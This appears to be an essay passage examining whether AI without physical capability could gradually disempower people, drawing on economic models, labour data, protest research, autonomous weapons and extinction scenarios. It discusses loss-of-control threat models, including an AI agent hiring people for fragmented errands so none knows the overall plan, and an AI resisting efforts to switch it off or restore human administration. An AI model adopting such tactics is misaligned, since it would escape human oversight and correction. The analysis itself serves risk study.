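| Robodebt | Calculating debts and demanding payment | Officials, the tribunal and the courts | Badly until 2019, since recipients had to disprove each debt |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Some of the choice of whom to investigate | Tax officials and the courts | Badly until 2019, since courts upheld full repayment |
| Companies in the MIT study | Drafting, searching and routine questions | Employees | Depends on their time, attention and knowledge |
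| Personal advice from Claude | Moral judgments and the wording of messages | The user | Usually well, but some users sent messages unchanged and regretted it |
| Google DeepMind's code | Writing most of the code | Engineers | People still steer or contribute to most changes |

The systems in this table with the least understanding had the most power over people's lives. Engineers closely check the most capable systems because faulty code would break the engineers' own products. Nobody at the Australian department had a comparable reason to check whether a casual worker had really earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when they had no work.

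## Do people keep economic leverage while machines cannot do physical work?

Institutions will hand decisions to software that understands very little, but software can't unload a truck or repair a power line. That limit could prevent the economic part of gradual disempowerment, because an economy that can't run without people must still give them a reason to take part (the participation constraint). How much this protects people depends on how much the economy needs physical work once cognitive work is cheap, and on whether the people who do that work can influence anything besides their own pay.

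### A bottleneck in numbers

Consider an economy that uses cognitive work, C, and physical work, P, which only people can do. Its output is

Y = [½C^ρ + ½P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually describe this with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). A low elasticity means each kind of work is of little use without the other, while a high elasticity means plenty of one kind can largely make up for a lack of the other.

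This example ignores capital and assumes that each kind of work earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. Physical work then receives a share P^ρ/(C^ρ + P^ρ) of all income. At the start, C and P both equal 1, so output is 1 and each kind of work earns half. Then AI takes over all the cognitive work and raises C to 10, while P stays at 1.

| After AI raises C to 10 | Elasticity 0.5 (ρ = −1) | Elasticity 2 (ρ = ½) |
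|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| People's share of income | 1/(1 + 1/10), about 91% | 1/(1 + √10), about 24% |
| People's total income | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| Output if everyone stops work | 0 | 2.5 |

The economy with elasticity 0.5 resembles house building. Ten times as many architectural plans don't produce ten times as many houses, because somebody has to lay the bricks. Plans become almost worthless, and the bricklayers collect nearly all the income. Output would never double, however much cognitive work AI did.

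An elasticity of 2 is more like banking. Banks used to need branches, cash vans and cleaners, and an app now does much of the same job with less physical work. At that elasticity, output more than quadruples, but about three quarters of it goes to whoever owns the AI.

Even then, people's total income rises slightly, from 1 to 1.04. Before AI, they did both kinds of work and earned all the income. Their share has now fallen to 24 percent, so this is relative disempowerment without a loss of average income. Manual workers' pay has doubled, but former office workers earn nothing. People's total income rises only if AI does far more work than the people it replaced. If AI only matched them, with C still at 1, people's income would halve. It would return to its old level once C reached about 2.4 with an elasticity of 0.5, but only at 9 with an elasticity of 2.

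The model leaves out what the office workers do next. If they all moved into manual jobs and doubled P to 2, pay per unit of physical work would fall from 1.65 to 1.39 with elasticity 0.5, and from 1.04 to 0.81 with elasticity 2. Both are still above the 0.5 that manual workers earned at the start. In reality, the move would be slow. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential. Licensing rules would protect electricians' pay but keep redundant accountants out of work for longer.

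The elasticity can also change over time. A building firm can't do without bricklayers this month, but over ten years it could switch to factory-made wall panels. Nobody knows what the elasticity would be for a whole economy with abundant AI. If it is well above 1 in the long run, physical work would protect people much less than one would guess from the disruption a strike could cause next week.

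### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, include capital and follow the economy over time. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. Adding numbers in a spreadsheet takes very little, but walking on two legs over uneven ground, which people find easy, takes a great deal. As computing improves, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking.

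Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do the same amount of any automated task. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

If machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the economy needs more than four units of capital per unit of labour to keep wages up. If they can do 90 percent, it needs more than nine. With less capital, there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, so people do some of those tasks too and earn no more than a machine.

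| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
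| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In this model, wages always collapse under full automation, but they can also collapse without it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the four scenarios, warns that wages may fall "even if full automation is never reached". The outcome depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative numbers, wages in an economy that never runs out of human tasks grow fastest when machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 percent a year, wages eventually stagnate at the level of a machine's earnings.

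Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario is the closest match to an economy with excellent AI and poor robots. They suggest that it could happen if AI quickly took over cognitive jobs. People would crowd into the remaining tasks and push wages down, until enough new capital made their work scarce again. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is based on a different scenario, baseline AGI. If machines can't do physical work, the better forecast from the same model is about a decade of very low wages followed by a recovery. That is less alarming than a permanent collapse, but people could lose a lot of political influence in a decade, and higher pay wouldn't automatically restore it.

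The recovery also depends on the economy being able to keep adding capital. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10 percent of income, labour eventually stops being scarce even under business as usual. Wages peak after about 10 years, and people lose their advantage over machines after 25 years.

Korinek and Suh also thought in 2024 that advances in robotics would probably expose non-routine manual jobs to much the same pressure as office jobs. Nottingham describes one reason to expect this, which is that companies have an incentive to automate any work that still earns people high wages. In the house-building economy, physical workers collect about 91 cents of every dollar, so a machine that could do their work would be very valuable, and cheap AI engineers would be available to design it. Companies have wanted robot cleaners for decades,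 so the incentive doesn't guarantee success, but it does direct money and talent towards automating physical work.

### Jobs that people might keep anyway

People could have paid work even if machines were better at everything. The oldest argument for this is comparative advantage. A computer that spends an hour planning someone's wardrobe can't spend that hour designing a drug, so it may make sense to leave the wardrobe to a person. This implies that some work would be left for people, but not that it would pay enough to live on. If another machine could do the job for a dollar an hour, nobody would have a commercial reason to pay a person more.

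Some customers also care who does the work. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still pay to watch human players. A dying patient might want a companion who can feel sympathy as well as express it. Many people would object on moral grounds to a machine sentencing someone to prison, even if its sentences were fairer.

Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. But in their simulation, a government that slows automation to maximize wage growth gives up little output at first and eventually almost all that the economy could have produced. A country would struggle to keep this up unless its neighbours did the same. People's preference for human workers could also weaken, particularly if machines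 come to give much better diagnoses or verdicts.

Judges and lawmakers do cognitive work, so AI's lack of physical skill does not protect their jobs. People keep these jobs only if society decides that they should. Judges and lawmakers receive a tiny part of national income but decide a great deal, so reserving a small number of such jobs for people could preserve more human influence than a large number of well-paid manual jobs.

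### The missing office jobs

White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, took these figures from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. If white-collar employment had kept growing at its 2005–2019 pace, there would be about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. Most of this shortfall comes from companies not hiring people rather than laying them off.

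We would expect roughly this pattern if AI were replacing cognitive work in an economy that still needed physical work. People without degrees also seem to be doing well. In September, a Wall Street Journal headline listed on Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* called their job market one of the best in years. But the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that office work would have kept growing as it did before 2020.

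Better evidence about AI comes from comparing workers or companies with different exposure to it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, after allowing for shocks to their employers. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work rather than help a person do it. They persisted when the researchers excluded technology companies, so problems specific to that industry can't fully explain them.

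AI agents may have a larger effect than chatbots. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) estimated each listed American company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price moved with weekly agent use. He compared these estimates with 34.8 million job postings. A company one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months, and 3.20 percent lower growth over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, the six-month gap was 4.73 percent. Postings for senior jobs did not decline significantly, and exposure to AI use in general made no significant difference once he accounted for exposure to agents.

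Share prices measure exposure only indirectly. A company's shares might fall as agents spread because its customers are switching to AI. The company would then hire less because its business is shrinking, not because agents do its staff's work. Tsyvinski did check the measure against what companies said about AI in securities filings and earnings calls.

Other research finds very little effect on employment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from that summer, in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. These results are compatible with a real effect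 on young people, because a survey about lost jobs doesn't count jobs that graduates never got, and a sharp fall in one age group may barely change national totals.

AI is therefore probably reducing entry-level hiring in some offices, but its share of the 1.5 million missing jobs is unknown. Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall, it would have removed less than 5 percent of the white-collar jobs that the old trend predicted. The effect may have started slowly because AI takes over tasks within jobs rather than whole jobs, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests. Physical work can be a bottleneck even within a single job, since a site manager whose AI writes every report still has to walk around the site.

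Some physical jobs have better prospects than others. Ramírez and colleagues expect growth in health care and construction, but decline in transportation and logistics, as well as in office support, retail and sales. The wholesaler's electrician customers may therefore have more secure jobs than its drivers.

### Robots in late 2026

The physical bottleneck lasts only as long as robots remain bad at most physical work, and very few general-purpose robots now do any work. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots for warehouses, listed its shares in New York in November at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility's entire revenue for the first half of the year was $174,362, with no robot sales. Nine facilities had committed to using its robots, but only one customer had confirmed using them. A $300 million order for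 1,000 robots came from a related party, with delivery due in 2027.

The rest of the industry is also small. The founder of LinkerBot, another robotics company, estimated that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. He thought a few thousand of them were actually working and that buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

The technology is improving faster than one would guess from these numbers. In September, the company Figure published results for humanoids that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Figure ran the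 test itself, on three kinds of chore. A 44 percent failure rate is too high to replace a human cleaner, but the improvement came from adding the human behaviour data, and developers can collect more of it.

Physical work therefore looks like a bottleneck to automation for the next few years, but it is unclear whether it will remain one after that. Accounts of gradual loss of control often cover several decades. Clumsy robots could delay the loss of economic leverage in these accounts without preventing it, unless people used the delay to secure some other source of influence.

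### Earning and steering

High wages for physical work don't ensure that people can influence what an economy produces, for whom, and whether it should change course. Wages can measure the share of output that people receive, but not their ability to steer the economy in these ways.

Suppose physical labor becomes so scarce that the wholesaler of building materials triples its drivers' pay. Software still chooses their routes, times each delivery and decides which customers to serve first. A driver can now afford a better house but has no more say than before in what the company does. Warehouses and delivery apps already work partly this way, using software to assign the items workers pick or the orders they collect. When AI agents hire people for errands through online services, the client is software too.

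An AI agent can get around much of its lack of physical skill and understanding by hiring people. It can pay one person to collect a parcel, another to rent a storage unit and a third to plug in a server. Each errand is reasonable, and none of the three needs to know the overall plan. The people can also deal with problems that the AI doesn't understand. A courier who finds a bridge closed will take another road without the AI's help.

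The predictive version still applies, because the AI has to work out which errands are worth paying for. Andon Labs' AI-run store in San Francisco loses money even though human staff handle its stock. Directing couriers is much easier than running a store, because feedback on whether an order arrived comes within the hour. AI could therefore direct a lot of routine physical work well before it could run the companies that need that work done.

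Scarcity gives these workers some power. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments, because workers with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions. A driver who hates one company's software can leave for another company. But if every company uses similar software to serve the same customers, the driver's choice of employer doesn't affect where the economy is going.

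Being needed has not always been enough even to raise workers' pay. During what historians call Engel's Pause, roughly from 1790 to 1830, British real wages stagnated while output per worker rose quickly, even though the new factories depended on human workers throughout. *Position*, the paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, explains this by citing the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that workers gain from new technology only if it makes an additional worker more productive and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Handloom weavers had little bargaining power because the power loom could do their work.

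### Could a strike change course?

In the bottleneck model, the power of a strike depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, physical workers receive 24 percent of income, but output would fall by 42 percent, from 4.33 to 2.5, if they all stopped working. The AI's owners could still hold out longer, because their income would fall by only about a quarter, from 3.29 to 2.5, while the strikers would earn nothing. With an elasticity of 0.5, all production would stop and neither side could hold out for long.

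A strike's success depends on more than how hard the workers are to replace. In October 2024, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States stopped work for three days and won a pay rise of about 62 percent over six years. They later won limits on automation in the ports. Air traffic controllers were at least as hard to replace in 1981, but President Ronald Reagan fired over 11,000 of them for striking illegally. The government kept a reduced number of flights going with supervisors, controllers who hadn't joined the strike and military staff. A strike by essential, highly skilled workers can fail if the employer can manage without them for a while and the state is willing to break the strike. Whether a state could break a strike by millions of people depends on its police and soldiers.

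The dockworkers' limits on automation are a modest example of steering, because they affected which machines the ports could use. Most bargaining covers much less, and American labour law generally obliges employers to negotiate over wages, hours and working conditions, but not over what the company makes or whom it serves. Strikers who wanted to change the direction of an economy that AI largely manages would first have to agree on what was wrong with it. That may be hard for people who see only their own part of the work, and they might have to ask an AI to explain the rest.

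Some workers would find it harder to organise than others. Power-line crews know each other, share a trade and can cause a blackout. People who run errands for AI agents may never meet, and if one person refuses a job, the agent can offer it to somebody else a minute later. Almost any physical worker might be easy to replace with another person, even if machines could not replace the workforce as a whole.

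Employers can also buy off the few workers who still have leverage. Data centre owners have good reason to pay their electricians extremely well, and so does each electrician to accept. This would be another case of Ngo's trade of autonomy for efficiency, since the workers would give up a chance to influence the economy in return for money now. Workers who want a say in how AI is used would do best to bargain for it early, before high wages make it worthwhile to build robots that could replace them.

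## Can the loss become permanent without machines that act physically?

Workers, voters and rebels who lose once can try again, so anyone claiming that a gradual loss of control would be permanent has to explain why every later attempt to reverse it would fail too. The failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way to restore it. A country that hasn't recovered after fifty years doesn't meet this standard unless something would also prevent it from recovering later.

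The analysis distinguishes this outcome from extinction and from an irreversible collapse, in which the survivors can't rebuild. People could be permanently disempowered while healthy and rich, and a catastrophe could kill billions without being permanent in any of these senses. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and E any of the three permanent outcomes. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

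where Q is the chance that people avoid all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens. If P(C) were 10 percent and Q were 90 percent, the first term would be 1 percent. Gradual disempowerment can fall under the second term, which forecasts of disasters leave out. The analysis doesn't estimate either term.

### Who carries out the order?

A government that ignores its people still needs somebody to break up their protests. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examines 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded a dictator's removal or a change of regime and the police couldn't contain them. The dictator then needs the army, whose leaders can attack the protesters, refuse to, or take power themselves. The table shows the number of times each outcome occurred in the paper's list of cases.

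| What the army did | Cases | Dictator gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Stayed out or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (one case too recent to count) |

Dictators stayed in office in only 7 of the 19 cases in which soldiers obeyed them. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, but the party leader's colleagues then removed him. In Thailand in 1973, the king intervened after soldiers had shot at students. Rulers therefore depend on political insiders as well as soldiers. AI without physical skill threatens to replace ministers and advisers first, because their work is cognitive. A ruler who governed through software would have fewer colleagues able to remove him, even if he still needed just as many soldiers.

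Soldiers' willingness to shoot depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if the ruler falls. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) describes how Saddam Hussein created a special guard under his younger son and filled it with relatives and members of loyal tribes. These men had good reason to fear any successor, so they defended him. Units chosen for loyalty may fight badly against other armies, but shooting at an unarmed crowd takes little military skill. AI could help a ruler choose such people, for example by searching officers' messages for signs of doubt. The AI would need a rough model of the officers but no physical skill.

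AI could also make quiet disobedience harder. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while violent campaigns are more likely to lead to desertion and switching sides. Shirking can be enough to help a nonviolent campaign. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016), an earlier brief, counts soldiers who stand by as defectors and reports that defection substantially raises such a campaign's chances. Today a lieutenant can arrive late and say that the road was blocked, but that excuse won't work if software tracks his vehicle and a drone films the road.

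Software can detect disobedience, but without machines that act physically, people still have to punish it. Two military policemen can arrest one officer, but if a battalion of 600 refuses to leave its barracks, other soldiers would have to confront 600 armed people, however quickly the software records the refusals. Christoph Dworschak, who studies why security forces defect, describes earlier work that traces defections to poor oversight and to soldiers' grievances. AI would improve oversight, but being watched all day might well add to the grievances. Surveillance is therefore most useful against a few reluctant soldiers, and much less useful once they learn how many others feel the same way.

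### Stopping the crowd from forming

Governments may have less need for obedient soldiers if surveillance keeps protests small. Chin and colleagues report that mass uprisings happen in less than 4 percent of years under autocratic rule, and that nearly 60 percent of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign. One reason is that loyal security forces break up movements early and frighten others into staying home. The 40 crises in the table are therefore unusual, because in each the protest had already grown too large for the police.

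Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government. The state then no longer depends on police being willing to attack protesters, or on protesters being too afraid to gather. An officer who would refuse to fire on 50,000 people might be willing to detain one organiser. People still make the arrests, but each one looks routine, and no officer has to decide whether to fire on a crowd.

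Kasirzadeh describes a related cycle in which governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with even more surveillance. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which introduces a dataset covering 1945 to 2013, finds that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since 2001. The decline began before modern AI, so language models can't have caused it, though they could make it worse.

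Predicting unrest is also harder than recording it. Protesters change their methods when the old ones stop working, so the software has to keep handling unfamiliar cases, where patchy knowledge fails. It could miss a new kind of gathering and let the crowd form, or flag thousands of harmless people, whose arrests might create the movement it was supposed to prevent. The coherence version of the world-model objection therefore gives some reason to doubt that such control would be permanent, but less reason to doubt that it could last several decades.

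Turkmenistan's rulers kept power without advanced AI. The security forces broke up protests of a few hundred people in 1995. When the president died in 2006, his successor kept favouring the same clan within those forces. A regime can outlive its ruler, but somebody has to keep rewarding the security forces, and each succession gives them a chance to support someone else.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a government can't motivate or punish an AI agent as it can a person, and the agent might break the law or undermine the regime. The argument applies to agents with wide freedom to act, and much less to a program that ranks citizens by risk and leaves enforcement to the police. Even if agents did bring down a dictatorship, its people wouldn't necessarily gain control of the agents.

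### Autonomous weapons

Some weapons already do part of a soldier's work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a UN panel's report that autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya, one of the first documented cases of weapons choosing targets without direct human control. Russia's Lancet drone uses a computing module to track targets by itself. Armies have a practical reason to want more autonomy, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

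These weapons remove the person who watches the target and might decide not to fire. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false and reported it as a malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes the role of human control in avoiding nuclear war and asks whether military AI could permit the same kind of disobedience. A machine could have an abort rule for cases its designers thought of, but Petrov had to recognise that something was wrong when his equipment indicated a real attack.

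Attack drones can do only a small part of a police force's work. They can kill people in a square, but they can't search a block of flats, staff a prison or guard a water plant overnight. People also build, transport, arm and repair the drones. When drones replace infantry, the opportunity to refuse passes to technicians and factory workers, who may be far fewer.

The fewer people an operation needs, the less likely it is that a refusal will stop it. Suppose an operation fails if any essential person refuses, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that everyone complies is about 0.004 percent with 1,000 essential people (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 61 percent with 50. These figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, because real soldiers influence each other and an army can usually manage without a few of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes the same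 point about coups, which used to take many conspirators but might take only a small group with highly advanced AI.

Fifty loyal technicians with enough drones might be able to terrorise a large unarmed population, and the drones would need little intelligence. But those fifty people would be extremely powerful, so this would be a concentration of power rather than a loss of control to machines. For all people to lose the power to refuse, machines would also have to load, repair and replace the weapons, which would take much better robots than existed in late 2026.

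### Could people switch the systems off?

People could also keep the power to refuse and be too dependent on AI to use it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an off switch solves the problem only if people can identify the danger in time, find it in machines they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. An AI system may run as many copies in several countries. Other software may already have acted on its output. Six things affect whether people can intervene:

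- whether they can locate the harmful process
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether somebody has the authority to stop it
- whether they can isolate the parts involved
- how much else depends on it
- whether an independent fallback exists

A software failure in 2024 shows how a sudden loss of computer systems can disrupt organizations that depend on them. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Banks, hospitals and airlines lost systems, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to restart them and delete a file by hand. By 25 July, the company reported that more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors were working again.

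No AI caused the failure, and six days is far too short for people to forget how to do their jobs. The failure is still useful evidence because one component did so much damage in so many places at once. It also shows that repair can depend on people who can physically reach the machines, which gives those people some power over any system that needs them. The airlines and hospitals were restoring a way of working they already understood, whereas a society that had used AI to run payments, logistics and public administration for forty years would have to build one that few living people had ever used.

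The cost of returning to human administration could discourage a government from trying, even if the change was worthwhile. Suppose the return would cost 40 percent of one year's output, while keeping the AI costs people 2 percent a year through decisions that serve them badly. The change would pay for itself after 20 years. A government that faces an election in four years would see a loss of 40 percent and a gain of 8 percent, so it would leave the problem to its successor. Later governments could make the same choice for a century, and the cost of switching back would probably rise as the last experienced administrators died.

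Whether this counts as permanent depends on what "realistic" means in the failure-mode analysis. The means of recovery would exist, but nobody would use them. GideonF's account of shutdownable AI treats a failure to coordinate as one path to permanent disempowerment. Calling the loss permanent seems too strong if cost is the only obstacle, because costs can change. A country could train administrators while the AI still worked, then hand over one province at a time. An AI able to run a tax office could probably teach people to run one, unless it was resisting them.

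The need for hardware also makes a permanent loss of control difficult. Companies typically replace servers after several years, and power lines and cooling systems need constant maintenance. Without capable robots, people would have to keep making, delivering and installing new equipment for as long as AI stayed in control. They might do so out of habit for a very long time, but anyone who wanted to end AI control would only have to persuade enough of them to stop.

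Dependence on limited AI is also less stable. If a system handles familiar conditions well but fails badly in a new kind of crisis, people have to work without it, whether or not they have prepared. The transition might be disastrous, but the system's failure would end their dependence on it. For dependence to last centuries, the AI would have to cope with centuries of unexpected events, and current systems can't do that according to the predictive and coherence versions of the objection.

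### From lost influence to lost food

Extinction requires a separate argument because people live almost everywhere, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt after institutions fail. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how it could happen without anyone intending to kill people. "Omnicide" means the killing of all or almost all humans. In the paper's story, language models handle business correspondence in 2026, and humanoid robots become common in 2027. Some governments grant robots legal rights, and AI advisers gain influence over politicians.

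From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and become the main producers and consumers. Solar panels and infrastructure for machines then become more profitable than farms in one region after another. As food runs short, people protest, but they have no economic or political power left, and machines kill those who turn violent. Most of the rest starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture.

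| Step | Could people do the physical work? | What might stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes business letters and advises politicians | Hardly any is involved | Bad results for those who chose the AI |
| Machines replace people as the main workers and customers | No, this step needs robots | Robots that stay bad at most jobs |
| Solar panels and data centres replace farms | Yes, if landowners sell and building crews earn enough | Higher food prices, which make farming pay again |
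| Pollution rises to levels that poison people | Yes, especially if the harm is slow or far away | Illness among the workers and their families |
| The state puts down violent protest | Yes, police and soldiers could do it | Refusal, particularly if their own families are hungry |
| Almost everyone starves | No, because too few workers would be left | The machines' need for maintenance |

The second step matters most. If people still do the physical work, employers have to pay them enough to eat, and workers use that money to bid for the output of the land. When food becomes scarce, its price rises, so some landowners go back to farming. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, this correction fails because robots do everything the economy needs and hardly anyone has money to buy food.

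Workers would be better protected than anyone else because they would earn wages. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, about a million people died while ships kept carrying grain and livestock out of the country. Farmers, carters and dockers did the physical work of exporting food, and soldiers guarded some of it. Most of them didn't intend to starve anyone, but they had rents to pay or orders to follow, and refusing would have put their families at risk.

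An AI-run economy could pay construction crews well to build over farmland while former office workers in another region went hungry. Each crew would see a legal contract for one field, and if it refused, another might accept. Absolute disempowerment of a large part of the population therefore doesn't require robots. It would be hardest to prevent if the victims had no useful work to withhold and the people doing the physical work had little contact with them.

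Extinction is different because the famine would eventually reach people whose work the machines needed. Chip factories and power stations need specialists, who need farmers, doctors and teachers for their children. Long before the last of them starved, equipment would break down with nobody to repair it. An AI that foresaw this would keep its workers fed, but a short-sighted one might keep buying farmland until its maintenance crews left to look for food. The short-sighted AI would be more dangerous to people in the meantime, but it would destroy what it needs to keep running.

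Slow pollution is harder to dismiss because workers might produce a poison for decades and learn too late what it did. Even so, the poison would have to reach nearly everyone, leave no refuge, and do enough damage before workers became too ill to continue production. Critch and Tsimerman show how an economy of robots could tolerate poisonous conditions, but not how one that runs on human labour could.

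They deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which would need neither robots nor force. People might find AI companions easier than partners and have fewer children. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before. Eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to fall to one. People would have centuries to reverse the decline, and any community that kept having larger families would make up a growing share of the population. Extinction this way would require culture to discourage having children almost everywhere for centuries.

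### Small harms that end in collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative account does not depend on a robot economy or an AI that plans ahead. Her example, set in 2040, is the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political obstacles have prevented an adequate basic income. Fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible. Poorly secured household devices have become tools for attacking power grids.

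An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust official announcements, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under the unusual conditions. Every country is busy with its own crisis, so nobody can organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

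The story follows four stages that Kasirzadeh takes from systems analysis. A disturbance starts somewhere, spreads through connections, grows as failures reinforce each other, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. The AI has to be good at persuasion and hacking, but it doesn't have to predict the collapse, and gaps in its knowledge make several of the failures more likely. The physical damage happens because power stations and hospitals already run on software, and because people do the rioting and most of the fighting.

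The ending is less convincing. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Those connections could make a collapse global, but they don't explain why survivors could never rebuild. Supply chains recovered from the pandemic within a few years, partly through the same connections that had spread the disruption.

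Jedlička's complaint that such accounts leave out corrective reactions applies here, because a blackout gives engineers an urgent reason to rebuild the grid and governments a reason to disconnect the software that failed. They might not succeed, since engineers could die in the wars and spare parts for large transformers could take years to replace even if factories survived. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires evidence that sufficient capacity could never return, and a long list of simultaneous disasters doesn't provide it.

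A collapse of this kind would also shut down much of the AI that helped to cause it, because data centres need electricity, replacement chips and maintenance workers, all of which would be scarce. The survivors might be desperately poor for generations and have far less power over nature than people have now, but their main obstacles would be hunger, war and lost knowledge rather than AI.
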